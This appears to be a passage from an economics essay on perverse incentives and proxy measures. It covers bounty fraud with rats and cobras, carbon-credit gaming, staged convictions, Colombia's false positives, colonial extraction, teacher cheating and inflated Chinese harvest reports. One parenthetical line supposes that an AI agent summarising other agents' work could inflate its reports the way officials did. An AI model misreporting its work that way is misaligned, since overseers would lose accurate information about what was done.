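After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city. They investigated and found that people in suburban villages were farming rats, and that smugglers were bringing more in from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Officials in British Hong Kong, who paid five cents a rat, suspected similar fraud. An inspector there heard of a meeting where rat catchers shared out rats that arrived in parcels, but he got there too late to catch anyone.

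These tricks did different amounts of harm. Killing a rat that had been smuggled into Hanoi left the city no better off, and the rat may have brought fleas with it. Releasing a rat without its tail kept a breeding animal alive, and a pair can produce 35 to 70 young a year. But the tails of those young would mostly go to other catchers, so a man had little reason to release a rat in the sewers beyond saving himself the trouble of killing it. A rat farmer could collect the bounty on the whole litter. Farms are therefore the more serious threat to a bounty, and one would expect them to appear once people had worked out that the city would go on paying.

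Nobody seems to know how many of the tails came from farms. Vann's account rests largely on French records, since the Vietnamese side is harder to recover, and French officials whose campaign was failing may have been glad to blame the locals. But the officials reported finding tailless rats and rat farms, which is better evidence than suspicion alone. There is less evidence that the scheme left Hanoi with more rats than before. Both The Week and Vann, speaking to Saigoneer, say it did, but neither gives a count of living rats before or after. Rats in a new sewer with no predators might well have multiplied without the bounty.

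When the authorities gave up on the bounty, they resorted to quarantining the sick, seizing corpses, and burning belongings and sometimes whole houses. Vann says these measures worked better against plague. They also provoked protests, not least because families could not give proper rites to bodies that had been incinerated.

### The cobras of Delhi

Economists usually call this kind of failure the "cobra effect", a term the German economist Horst Siebert coined in a 2001 book of that name. In the story, the British rulers of Delhi offer a bounty for dead cobras, and residents start to breed cobras for the money. When the government finds out and cancels the bounty, the breeders release their worthless snakes, and Delhi ends up with more cobras than before. The idea is much older than Siebert's book. Mark Twain joked in his autobiography that a bounty was the best way to increase snakes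 in India.

Le Breton (2024) points out in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* that there is little evidence for the cobra story. Bibek Debroy, who chaired the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, wrote in The Week that he thought it a wonderful story but had seen nothing to suggest that it happened. Vann told the Freakonomics podcast that he is pushing to replace the term "the cobra effect" with "the rat effect".

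The most detailed search for its origin is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, published in 2025 by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society. Snake bounties certainly existed. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a large province in the south, began paying two annas (three old pence) for every venomous snake killed. It paid for 74 snakes that March and 425,057 in March 1873. Over the year it paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 the government restricted the reward to cobras and cut it to one anna.

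A London newspaper that September reported an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the rewards. It also gave a reason for doubt, since Madras had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. In the counterfeiting condition, this means c was too low for breeding to compete. The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the government cut the bounty because of its cost, not because of fraud. The cost was alarming, especially as many districts had hardly taken part yet. But the newspaper mentioned both explanations, and officials could not have told from the rise from 74 snakes to 425,057 whether word was spreading among honest hunters or someone had found a way to cheat. Cost is the likelier explanation, but suspicion of fraud may have contributed to the decision.

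The allegation then grew without anybody adding evidence. In 1876 an English provincial paper repeated an insinuation that nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal had grown up in back yards. That would have meant over 74,000 home-reared snakes in a year, based on the paper's own figure of 82,391 cobras. In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because this would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case of anyone breeding them.

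Ten years later, the same government consulted some naturalists. H. M. Phipson of the Bombay Natural History Society replied that breeding snakes for the reward was "highly improbable", and that as far as he knew cobras had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs in the jungle and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, also dismissed the objection. He wrote that venomous snakes took so long to reach full size that breeding them would never pay. Fayrer wanted more bounties, so he was not neutral, but he also had good reason to want a scheme that killed snakes.

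His argument is slightly weaker than it looks, because Phipson's egg collectors could claim the bounty on hatchlings, which cost almost nothing to raise. This is still very different from the cobra effect, because the eggs came from wild snakes and would have hatched anyway. At worst, the government paid the full bounty for some young snakes that would have died before they could bite anyone, and Phipson thought it should encourage the practice.

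The closest match to the legend in the documents is a forecast by Dr Edward Nicholson. In 1873 he tried a bounty of eight annas per cobra at Bangalore, and villagers brought him bags of as many as twenty at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, far fewer arrived. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) quotes his conclusion that a low reward would make no perceptible difference to the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to fetch them from distant places and keep them alive "until required for the market". He expected the government to spend without limit and Bangalore to have nearly as many cobras as ever. His analysis of the incentive is good, and the trade he described resembles the rat smuggling that the French later reported. But he was only predicting this trade, and he did not predict that people would breed cobras.

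None of this took place in Delhi. In 1878 Fayrer listed a reward of two annas per snake in the Punjab, which then included Delhi, so a bounty in Delhi is believable. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution anywhere in British India. The society is a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term, and the lack of records doesn't prove that nobody bred snakes for money. But the burden of proof is on those who tell the story, and the mass release of snakes it describes has no known source.

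### Waste gas made to be destroyed

Chemical plants offer better evidence than snakes that people will produce a nuisance to be paid for removing it. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a little HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits to cover their own emissions. The rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and HFC-23 was cheap to burn. Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

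If a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and its HFC-23 waste comes to 2% of output, it burns 20 tonnes of the gas and earns 234,000 credits. If its managers let the waste rise to 3%, it burns 30 tonnes and earns 351,000. An engineer who then brought the waste back to 2% would reduce the company's earnings by 117,000 credits.

If the plant burns all the extra gas, the gas does no harm, but the credits do, because each one lets a buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in exchange for destroying gas that would not otherwise have existed. Regulators anticipated this and limited both the amount of refrigerant and the proportion of waste for which a plant could claim. Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined the plants' own monitoring data under these limits and found that some plants had produced less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it,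 and more when they could.

Russian plants earned credits through a separate Kyoto scheme. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, examined every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. All of them raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn extra credits. It is hard to think of another reason for all of them to become so much more wasteful just when waste became valuable, though there were only a handful of projects and a before-and-after comparison can miss other changes. The European Union, the main market for such credits, stopped accepting those from HFC-23 projects in 2013.

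An auditor who checked the incinerators would have found nothing wrong, because the plants had produced and destroyed every tonne they claimed. In the counterfeiting condition, p was close to zero. To detect the problem, a regulator had to know how much waste a plant would have produced without the payments, which no meter can measure. This is also why most of these cases look more like proxy failure than corruption. A manager who stayed within the limits broke no rule by running the plant carelessly.

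### Convictions for sale

Eighteenth-century England had almost no professional police, so the state relied on rewards to get criminals caught. Under an Act of Parliament, from 1692 the state paid £40 to those who secured the conviction of a highway robber, more than a labourer could expect to earn in a year. At times, royal proclamations added £100 for robberies in and around London. Private individuals known as thief-takers made a living from these rewards and from fees paid by victims who wanted their property back.

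The reward depended on a conviction, and real highwaymen were hard to convict. The thief-taker had to find the man, survive the arrest and persuade witnesses to appear. It was much easier to convict a poor young man with no friends. In the early 1750s, a gang led by Stephen McDaniel and John Berry staged robberies to collect the rewards. One member would befriend such a man and talk him into a robbery, another would play the victim, and a third would make the arrest. The gang would share the money after the trial.

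Joseph Cox, a constable in Kent, exposed them in 1754. Thomas Blee, a gang member, had led two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to Deptford to rob James Salmon, who was also in the gang. A jury at Maidstone convicted both young men before Cox revealed the plot. He was too late for Joshua Kidden, who had been hanged that February for a robbery that never happened. The supposed victim, Mary Jones, was working with the gang.

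The gang's two methods did different kinds of harm. At Deptford the robbery was real, but Kelly and Ellis would probably not have committed it without Blee, so the gang was adding to the crime that the state was paying to reduce. In Kidden's case there was no robbery, only perjury, which put a false entry in the state's count of convicted robbers and led to an innocent man's death. Both methods produced convictions that qualified for the reward, because the courts had certified them.

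The expected penalty was small because a hanged victim could not appeal and few people were likely to believe a condemned man. Even after Cox exposed the gang, courts struggled to punish its members. Four were sentenced to prison and the pillory for conspiracy, and a crowd stoned one of them, James Egan, to death in the pillory. In 1756 a jury convicted McDaniel, Berry and Jones of murdering Kidden, but they escaped execution because it was unclear whether causing a man's execution by perjury was legally murder.

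It is hard to say how common such plots were, since a successful one left behind only an ordinary conviction. The historian Ruth Paley argued in *Thief-takers in London in the Age of the McDaniel Gang* (1989) that the gang was far from unique. Parliament nevertheless kept rewards for convictions until 1818, and salaried police only gradually replaced the thief-takers.

### Colombia's false positives

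After Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, his government pressed the army hard to show results against the FARC and other armed groups. It judged units largely by how many enemies they killed, as American commanders had done in Vietnam. Soldiers who reported kills could earn leave, medals, money and better prospects of promotion.

Some units met this demand by murdering civilians. Recruiters promised poor young men work in another part of the country and handed them over to soldiers, who shot them, put weapons beside the bodies and reported combat deaths. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The practice became a national scandal in 2008, when the bodies of young men who had disappeared from Soacha, a poor municipality next to Bogotá, turned up hundreds of kilometres away, presented as guerrillas. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal set up under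 the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, reported at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008.

For a soldier, killing an unarmed man and reporting him as a combatant was much safer than fighting an armed one. Whether he got away with it depended on whether anyone investigated. In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and colleagues (2020) tested both parts of this calculation by comparing Colombian municipalities before and after the government strengthened the incentives.

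They used the rank of the officers in charge of local brigades to identify who had most to gain, and the quality of local judicial institutions to identify where the expected penalty was lowest. The pressure for results should have weighed more heavily on colonels, who still hoped to become generals, than on generals, who had less left to gain. False positives rose significantly more in municipalities where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades, and also where the courts were weaker. The counterfeiting condition predicts both results, since the prospect of promotion raises r and a weak court lowers pF.

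The army did not assign colonels at random, and places with weak courts differ from other places in many ways, including how much fighting they see. The comparison over time accounts for lasting differences between municipalities, but not for other changes after 2002 that were specific to those places. The evidence is stronger because two separate predictions, one about colonels and one about courts, came out right, and an alternative explanation would have to account for both. Underreporting probably works against the finding about courts, because fewer murders come to light where judges are weak or frightened. The real gap between those municipalities and the rest may therefore be wider than the recorded one.

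## Revenue and crop quotas in colonial rule

The young men from Soacha had no part in the arrangement between Colombia's government and its army, but they were killed because of it. Colonial governments made similar arrangements on a much larger scale. Kings and boards of directors in Europe wanted money from territories they would probably never visit, so they rewarded the officials and companies who sent home revenue, rubber or sugar. These agents commanded armed men or could call for them, so unlike a factory worker on piece rates, they could force other people to do the work for almost no pay.

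Harm to third parties, the people who suffer from a bargain they did not make, can be enormous even when the proxy measure does not fail. When officials squeeze revenue out of starving farmers, the same accounts are misleading if the ruler takes revenue as a sign that the province is governed well, but accurate if he wants only the money.

Colonial rulers were so far away that they had little besides the accounts to judge by. In the 1760s a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta, so directors who asked a question waited about a year for the answer. Few Europeans lived far from the ports, and those who did relied on chiefs, landlords and local tax collectors to tell them who could pay. But cargoes arrived regularly, and a clerk in Amsterdam or Antwerp could weigh the coffee or rubber and compare the total with last year's, though he couldn't tell from the weight whether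 the people who had grown or gathered it had enough to eat.

### When somebody else does the work

In the model of the best piece rate, the agent stops because effort becomes more burdensome as he does more of it. An official who orders a village to work another ten days doesn't get tired from that work. He has to pay for guards and threats, but the villagers bear the rest of the burden.

Suppose that delivering a units costs the villagers ½a² in labour, hunger and neglected fields, and that forcing them to do it costs the official a tenth as much. The ruler values each unit at 1 and counts units, so the measure and his goal are identical and there is no distortion at all. If the official keeps a share b of each unit, he pushes the villagers until one more unit costs him as much as it brings in, which gives

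a = 10b.

A revenue farmer pays the ruler a fixed sum and keeps whatever he collects beyond it, so for him b = 1. He extracts ten units at a cost to himself of 5, which leaves a surplus of 5 for him and the ruler to share, while the villagers lose 50. If he had to do the work himself, he would stop at one unit, for a surplus of ½. Someone who counted everybody's costs would stop just short of one unit.

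A better measure would not help these villagers, because the ruler's measure already tracks exactly what he wants. In the model, the official would take less only if taking it became harder or riskier for him. In practice, villagers could sometimes make it so by running away or fighting back, and a ruler could do so by punishing the official.

### Rubber from the Congo

Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. To keep his claim, he had to show that a state existed there. This was expensive, so in 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and its raw materials state property. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber. Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two northern river basins, and he held a large stake in both (Lowes and Montero, 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*).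 His goal was income, and the proxy measure was the weight of rubber delivered.

The companies' European agents counted the men in each village and required each man to bring in about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The agents earned more when they sent more rubber. One of them told Roger Casement, a British consul who travelled through the region in 1903, that he drew a commission of 2% on his turnover. For part of the 1890s, the state's officials also earned bonuses on rubber and ivory, and the bonuses were larger when the officials had paid less for the goods.

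Casement watched a rubber market at Bongandanga, an Abir station, where armed guards had marched in 242 men from a district about twenty miles away. An agent watched from his verandah as each basket was weighed. Men with enough rubber got a knife, some beads or a little salt. The guards took those who were seriously short to a prison, the *maison des otages* (house of hostages). Casement estimated that three of the men had together brought in rubber worth about £2 in Europe and received goods that had cost under a shilling.

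Villagers might have collected rubber willingly for a better price, but that would have reduced the companies' profits. An acquaintance of Casement's recorded in his diary that a state officer told him the amount of rubber depended on the number of guns, not the number of bales of cloth. One company had 150 guns in its district and got ten tons a month, while the state's post on another river got thirteen tons a month with 130 guns.

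The agents also learned whom to threaten. In one village Casement found two sentries guarding fifteen women, eleven of whom they had seized because their husbands owed rubber. When he asked why they had not seized the husbands, the chief sentry answered that men in custody could not collect rubber, whereas a man whose wife was a prisoner would bring it quickly and in full. This was cruel, but it made sense as a way to get rubber. Other punishments made it harder for villages to deliver what they owed. When a village on Lake Mantumba fell behind with the fish it owed to an army camp, troops took away ten men and eight canoes. A neighbour told Casement that this was stupid, because the village needed both to catch fish.

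The severed hands for which the Congo became notorious came partly from a separate count, of cartridges. Officers wanted soldiers to use ammunition only for its intended purpose but could not watch every patrol. According to the officer in the diary, a corporal who went out for rubber had to return each unused cartridge and bring back a right hand for each one he had used. Soldiers sometimes shot an animal and then cut a hand off a living man to account for the cartridge. Like the rat's tail in Hanoi, a hand was weaker proof of death than officials supposed, because its owner could still be alive.

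The officer also said that the state's men on one river had used 6,000 cartridges in six months. The diarist inferred that they had killed or mutilated more than 6,000 people, because villagers had told him that soldiers also killed children with the butts of their guns. This estimate is unreliable because it assumes that soldiers accounted for every round, and the cartridge figure comes second-hand from an officer who had since died. But other witnesses independently described the demand for hands, and the practice itself is not in serious doubt.

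In 1904 Leopold appointed a Commission of Inquiry made up of a Belgian lawyer, a judge from the Congo's own appeal court and a Swiss jurist, all of whom he could expect to give him a friendly hearing. Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Administration* (1906) condensed their findings for the Baptist Missionary Society and added notes from missionaries, so its commentary is hostile to Leopold, but the findings are damaging even without it. The Commission established that staff at the Abir posts it visited habitually imprisoned women as hostages, flogged rubber collectors and forced chiefs to do servile labour. A chief from one village claimed that sentries had murdered 120 of his people, though the Commission did not vouch for the number.

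The mutilations remained disputed. Several people who had lost a hand told the Commission that soldiers or sentries had wounded them, taken them for dead and cut off the hand. The Commission thought that cutting up corpses was an old local custom, sometimes used to prove a killing, but the missionaries denied that the custom existed. A boy named Epondo had accused a sentry of cutting off his left hand, and Casement treated the case as proved beyond doubt, but Epondo later told the Commission that he had lost the hand while hunting. This damages Casement's best single case but does little to the larger account, much of which the Commission confirmed from other witnesses and from documents.

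The law required villagers to work forty hours a month. To collect rubber, many had to walk for two days or more, build a shelter, search for vines and carry the rubber to a post. They then had only two or three days at home before they set out again. Men in one Abir district spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest, according to Lowes and Montero. Their fields suffered, and malnutrition made them more vulnerable to disease. These harms did not affect the weight of the rubber they delivered, at least while the vines lasted.

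Leopold's government received reports of the violence, although Abir had made it difficult to learn what happened in its concession. No magistrate lived there, and the nearest court was about 270 miles from Bongandanga. The officer who was supposed to supervise the company travelled on its steamers as its guest. In June 1903 Abir ordered those steamers to stop carrying letters for the missionaries, the only other Europeans who lived in the concession. The Commission read state officers' reports of expeditions they had undertaken merely because taxes were late, and found that the officers wrote quite openly of surprise attacks, booty and prisoners of war. Their superiors added comments on tactics and rarely asked whether force had been justified.

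### Coffee and sugar from Java

The Dutch in Java had the advantage of a dense population and an aristocracy that already knew how to tax it. In 1830 the new governor-general, Johannes van den Bosch, began to introduce the Cultivation System. The Netherlands was deep in debt and wanted the colony to yield a surplus. The government required villages to grow coffee, sugar or indigo and hand over the crop at a low fixed price, rather than relying on a tax in money. A village was supposed to set aside a fifth of its land for this and owe no land tax, but many gave more land or labour than that and paid the tax as well.

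Salaries alone might not have persuaded officials to press villagers hard, so the government also paid crop percentages (*cultuurprocenten*), bonuses in proportion to the crops that an official's district delivered. Both Dutch officials and the regents, the Javanese aristocrats through whom the Dutch governed, received these bonuses, so both had a reason to ask for more. Dutch officials might otherwise have relied on the regents to warn them that villagers were being pressed too hard.

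Nobody earned a percentage on rice, which the villagers lived on. Sugar cane needed the same irrigated fields and much of the same labour, and it stood in the ground for more than a year, which could delay the next rice planting. This resembles the case of the inspectors who moved from the chemical plant to the shops, except that the officials who received the reward did not do the work. A peasant might know that he should be planting rice, but his judgement mattered little if the regent wanted cane.

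Famine struck Cirebon, on the north coast, in the mid-1840s, and Demak and Grobogan in Central Java at the end of the decade. Historians often repeat that Demak's population fell from 336,000 to 120,000. Much of that fall was due to people fleeing, though many did die. It is also uncertain how far the Cultivation System was to blame, since harvests failed, disease spread, and officials insisted on land tax when people had nothing left to pay it with. The historian Robert Elson took a fairly favourable view of the system as a whole, arguing that it brought more trade and paid work to many places. Even on his account, some districts suffered terribly, and officials paid by percentage were badly placed to notice in time.

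The sugar industry also had lasting effects. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2020) compared the places where the Dutch processed sugar with other sites where they might plausibly have built a factory. According to *Colonial policies can result in economic growth* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, areas near the old factories are now more industrialised and have more public infrastructure, and the people there are richer and better educated. Dell and Olken also compared villages near the edges of the areas that supplied each factory. Villages that had to grow cane have more schools and more village-owned land than those that didn't, and their people are substantially better educated.

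These gains are real, and they count against any claim that colonial extraction always leaves a place poorer, but they do not show that Java gained from the Cultivation System. The comparison sites were also in Java, under the same colonial government, so the study measures the effect of living near a sugar factory but not the effect of living under colonial rule. Later gains, such as a school opened in a cane village in 1900, also did nothing for families that starved in 1849.

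### Land revenue in Bengal and Madras

The East India Company, a trading company with shareholders in London, acquired the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal in 1765. Its directors wanted to fund their army, buy Indian goods for export and pay dividends, and from 1767 they also owed the British government £400,000 a year. They judged the new possession largely by its net revenue. Local contractors did most of the collecting. Each promised a sum for the year and kept what he could get above it, so b in the model was close to 1. A contractor also had little reason to care if he expected his villages to be ruined by the following year, since he might no longer hold the contract.

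Richard Becher, the Company's representative at the nawab's court, warned in 1769 that the people were worse off than before the Company took over. The rains failed that year, and famine followed in 1770. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the new governor, reported to the directors that net collections had been about 15.3 million rupees in the last year before the drought. They then fell to 13.1 million, rose to 14.0 million in the famine year, and reached 15.7 million the year after.

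Hastings believed that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and he told the directors that revenue had not fallen with them because it had been "violently kept up to its former standard". One means was a charge called *najai*, under which the surviving cultivators of a village made up the tax of neighbours who had died or fled. The more people died, the more each survivor had to pay, so the total could remain steady through a catastrophe. The charge protected revenue very effectively, but it made revenue a badly misleading measure of how the inhabitants were faring.

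Hastings's estimate implies perhaps ten million deaths, but historians dispute it. Nobody had counted the population, and the famine was severe in some districts and much milder in others. The historian Rajat Datta has argued for a far lower toll. Historians also disagree about how much to blame the drought, the Company's taxes and the grain trade. The drought would have caused hunger under any government, but sharp tax cuts would have left people with more money to buy food. By its own figures, the Company collected almost as much as usual.

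In 1772 Hastings's government auctioned the right to collect revenue on five-year leases. A longer lease should have given the holder more reason to look after the land, but speculators bid more than many districts could pay, then squeezed the cultivators or defaulted. The Company was misled because it treated bids as a measure of revenue, when they showed only what bidders were willing to promise.

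Madras had a different system by the nineteenth century. In much of the province, the Company assessed each cultivator directly and used salaried Indian officials to collect the revenue. These officials received no share of it, but one who fell behind risked losing his post. Since 1816 they had also controlled the local police. After members of Parliament alleged that the officials were torturing people, the Madras government appointed three commissioners to investigate.

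The commissioners reported in 1855 that officials widely used torture to collect revenue. Officials tied people in a bent position and left them in the sun, or crushed their fingers in a wooden press called a *kittee*. They did this sometimes to collect the Company's tax and sometimes to get bribes for themselves. A victim who wanted to complain might have to travel far to reach a European officer, and then go through staff who worked with his torturer.

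The commissioners cleared the European officers of encouraging torture and blamed their Indian subordinates. Anupama Rao and other historians distrust that verdict because it let the government condemn torture without asking whether its own revenue demands had caused it. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a European officer who set the assessment and checked only whether it had been collected could cause torture without ordering it. Still, the inquiry is evidence that the Company's government was willing to investigate, though only after Parliament had embarrassed it.

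### When the loss reached the ruler

The rulers of all three territories received a great deal of money. The Dutch treasury took in more than 800 million guilders from the Indies between 1831 and 1877, and in the 1850s income from the Indies made up roughly a third of the state's revenue. The Belgian professor Félicien Cattier, whom Macalpine cites, estimated that Leopold's private domain in the Congo had yielded at least 70 million francs in ten years. Leopold spent some of this on his palace at Laeken. The hunger and killing count as a proxy failure only if these rulers wanted something besides money.

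Colonial rulers often claimed to care about their subjects' welfare. Leopold had won European consent to his colony in the Congo by promising to end the slave trade, and his regulations required agents to pay villagers fairly. But a ruler misled by his numbers should change course when he learns the truth, and Leopold's government had several chances to do so. In 1901 the appeal court at Boma, the capital, found that the heads of one company had encouraged agents to disregard people's rights, property and lives. It also noted that some state officials had tolerated the seizure of women. Two and a half years later, Casement still found women in custody. When the Commission proposed taking away the companies' power to compel labour, Leopold referred its suggestions to another commission. The state owned half the shares in some of these companies, which may explain the delay.

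Some of the damage still fell on the rulers, most clearly through the destruction of rubber vines. Most of the Congo's rubber came from *Landolphia*, a delicate climber that collectors were supposed to tap through small cuts. Cutting the plant down was quicker, and villagers who feared the hostage house often did so despite the state's prohibition. Agents had little reason to stop them. Suppose a stand of vines yields 10 kilograms a year if collectors tap it carefully, or 60 kilograms at once if they destroy it. An agent who will go home after three years gets commission on 30 kilograms if he protects the vines and on 60 if he doesn't. Careful tapping would have yielded 300 kilograms over the thirty years of Abir's contract.

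By 1905, thirteen years into the contract, the two companies had nearly exhausted the rubber in their territories, and they left the following year. The exhaustion ended the income from those vines, but it is less certain that it made the shareholders poorer than careful tapping would have done. Cheap plantation rubber from Asia flooded the market after 1910 and the price collapsed, so vines saved for 1915 would have been worth much less. An owner who foresaw this might have wanted his agents to strip the forest quickly.

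People could also leave. Around Lake Mantumba the state began to demand rubber in 1893 and got it only by continual fighting. Many villagers fled across the river into French territory. Officials gave up on rubber there after four or five years, and Casement estimated that the lakeside population had fallen by 60 or 70% in a decade. He thought sleeping sickness had contributed, but mainly blamed the rubber campaign. The Commission likewise concluded that force always emptied the country around a post, even when it brought an immediate gain. In Bengal the loss took longer to show. In 1789 Lord Cornwallis, then governor-general, declared that a third of the Company's territory was jungle inhabited only by wild beasts. He was arguing for a reform of the land tax and probably exaggerated, but abandoned land produced no revenue.

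Others fought. According to a document from Abir's director, villagers killed or wounded 142 of the firm's sentries in the first seven months of 1905. In 1783 peasants in Rangpur, in northern Bengal, rose against a revenue farmer named Debi Singh, and the Company had to send troops. Such revolts did not bring down the government in either place, but they raised the cost of collecting each additional kilogram or rupee, which is the only thing that restrains the official in the model.

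The companies in the Congo also wrecked the authority of the chiefs, on whom any cheaper form of rule would have depended. In July 1902, 44 chiefs were in prison around a single post. Sentries from other regions took over the villages, settled disputes and made the elders carry rubbish. The Commission wanted to remove the sentries and have the chiefs collect the tax instead. Missionaries objected that this would turn the chiefs into sentries, and gave the example of Ibuka, a young chief the state had hired to collect what it demanded. The state paid him by results, and he went from having two wives when he started to about a hundred later on.

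Lowes and Montero found traces of this more than a century later. They compared people just inside the old borders of the two concessions with people just outside them. Officials had drawn the borders along river basins they had barely explored, so the two sides should have been similar beforehand, and the available data suggest that they were. People inside are now less educated, poorer and less healthy. In a survey of 520 people in a town on the edge of one concession, those whose families came from inside it were 35 percentage points less likely to report that their village chief was elected. They also reported that their chiefs did less to maintain roads and schools. They reported more trust in other people, perhaps because villagers whose chiefs do little for them have to rely on each other.

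The comparison may understate the damage, because some of the people just outside Abir's border had suffered too. Casement found another company there, La Lulanga, whose armed guards seized women and collected rubber in much the same way. The Congo and Java turned out so differently partly because Java's sugar industry needed factories and roads that remained useful, while Abir and Anversoise needed little more than men and guns.

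Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of ten million deaths in the Congo as a whole between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. Historians disagree about the total and how much of it to attribute to rubber, because no census existed at the start of that period and epidemics also killed many people. Neither Leopold nor the companies bore this loss, except where the companies ran short of collectors.

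Casement's report caused an outcry in Britain, but Belgian politicians would not accept a foreign document as a basis for debate, according to the Zinn Education Project, and argued instead from the report of Leopold's own Commission. Leopold lost the colony in 1908, when Belgium annexed it. Belgium took over the colony's debts, agreed to finish some of the king's building projects, and also granted him fifty million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

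## False reports passed up a hierarchy

Leopold's clerks could weigh the rubber that arrived in Antwerp, so an agent in the Congo had little to gain by overstating his shipments. But many principals see only a written figure from someone whose job may depend on it. If that figure is false, the officials who pass it up may have good reason not to correct it, and the principal may make expensive decisions based on it.

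### Altered answers in Chicago

Teachers who collect their pupils' answer sheets can raise the scores by changing answers. In 1996, new leaders of the Chicago public schools gave teachers more reason to do so when they put schools with low reading scores on probation and threatened to reconstitute them. They also required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score before moving up.

To find out how many teachers cheated, Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, examined the answers that the city's pupils had given to each question on a standard test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs. One was a class whose scores jumped and then stalled, since altered answers teach nobody anything. In the published version, Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and calculated

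(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets 1.81. A gifted teacher's pupils might rank 0.95 and then an ordinary 0.5, which gives only 1.15.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how unlikely each class's strangest block was, given the pupils' backgrounds and their other test scores. They also looked for classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

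An honest class can have odd scores or odd answers by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classes had both than chance would produce. Suppose 100 of 1,000 classes have odd scores and 100 have odd answers. If the two signs were unrelated, about ten classes would have both. If 50 do, about 40 of them probably cheated. With a more careful version of this calculation, Jacob and Levitt found cheating in 4 to 5% of classrooms, or about 200 a year.

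The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many moderate cases when the researchers tested it on answers they had altered themselves. It also can't tell whether a teacher changed the sheets afterwards, gave out answers during the test or taught from a copy of it beforehand.

In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) describe a retest that gave the best evidence that they had found cheating. In spring 2002, more than 100 classrooms took another test under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains. Jacob and Levitt could therefore tell cheating teachers from outstanding ones, which a principal who looks only at scores can't do.

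Cheating rose sharply after 1996 in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in the others. It was rarer where two grades shared a room and took different exams, which made cheating harder, and where more of the pupils' scores didn't count, which made cheating less useful. The counterfeiting condition for rat tails predicts this pattern.

Cheating also clustered by school. Teachers under the same threat may have had the same idea independently, and administrators may have done some of the cheating. But the head of a school on probation also has little reason to question a class that has done surprisingly well.

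### How the error grows

Suppose, as an illustration, that a village harvests 200 tonnes of grain and its leader reports 300. The township head thinks this is too high. If he corrects it, his township will fall behind its neighbours and he will have to explain why. If he forwards it, he will get some of the credit. The county official who judges him by the township's total then faces the same choice, as does everyone above. They don't need to conspire. (An AI agent that reports on work it gave to other AI agents could be in a similar position.)

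Small exaggerations compound as a report moves up the hierarchy. If the village leader and the four officials above him each add 8%, a harvest of 200 is reported to the capital as 294. But if each of those four officials passes on only half the warnings he receives, one warning in sixteen reaches the capital.

The false report harms the village when the state acts on it. Suppose the harvest is 200 and the state takes a quarter of the reported amount. If the report is honest, the state takes 50 and leaves 150, but if the report is 300, it takes 75 and leaves 125. If the villagers need 140 to last until the next harvest, the false report makes them go hungry even though the harvest was adequate.

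The following year can be worse. Officials in the capital believe grain is plentiful, so they move some of the village's land and workers to other uses, and the harvest falls to 180. The village leader can't report this without raising questions about last year's figure, so he reports 300 again. The state takes another 75, which leaves the village with 105.

### The harvest of 1958

Something very like this happened in China during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialise the country rapidly. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, by Meng, Qian and Yared (2015).

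Local officials competed to please Mao by reporting record harvests, which they called sputniks after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how quickly the claims grew. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed to have grown about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By September a claim from Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre. All 22 provinces in the paper's data overstated that year's harvest. Jilin's figure was only 13% too high, but Sichuan's was double the actual harvest, and Shandong reported 50 million tonnes when it had about 12 million.

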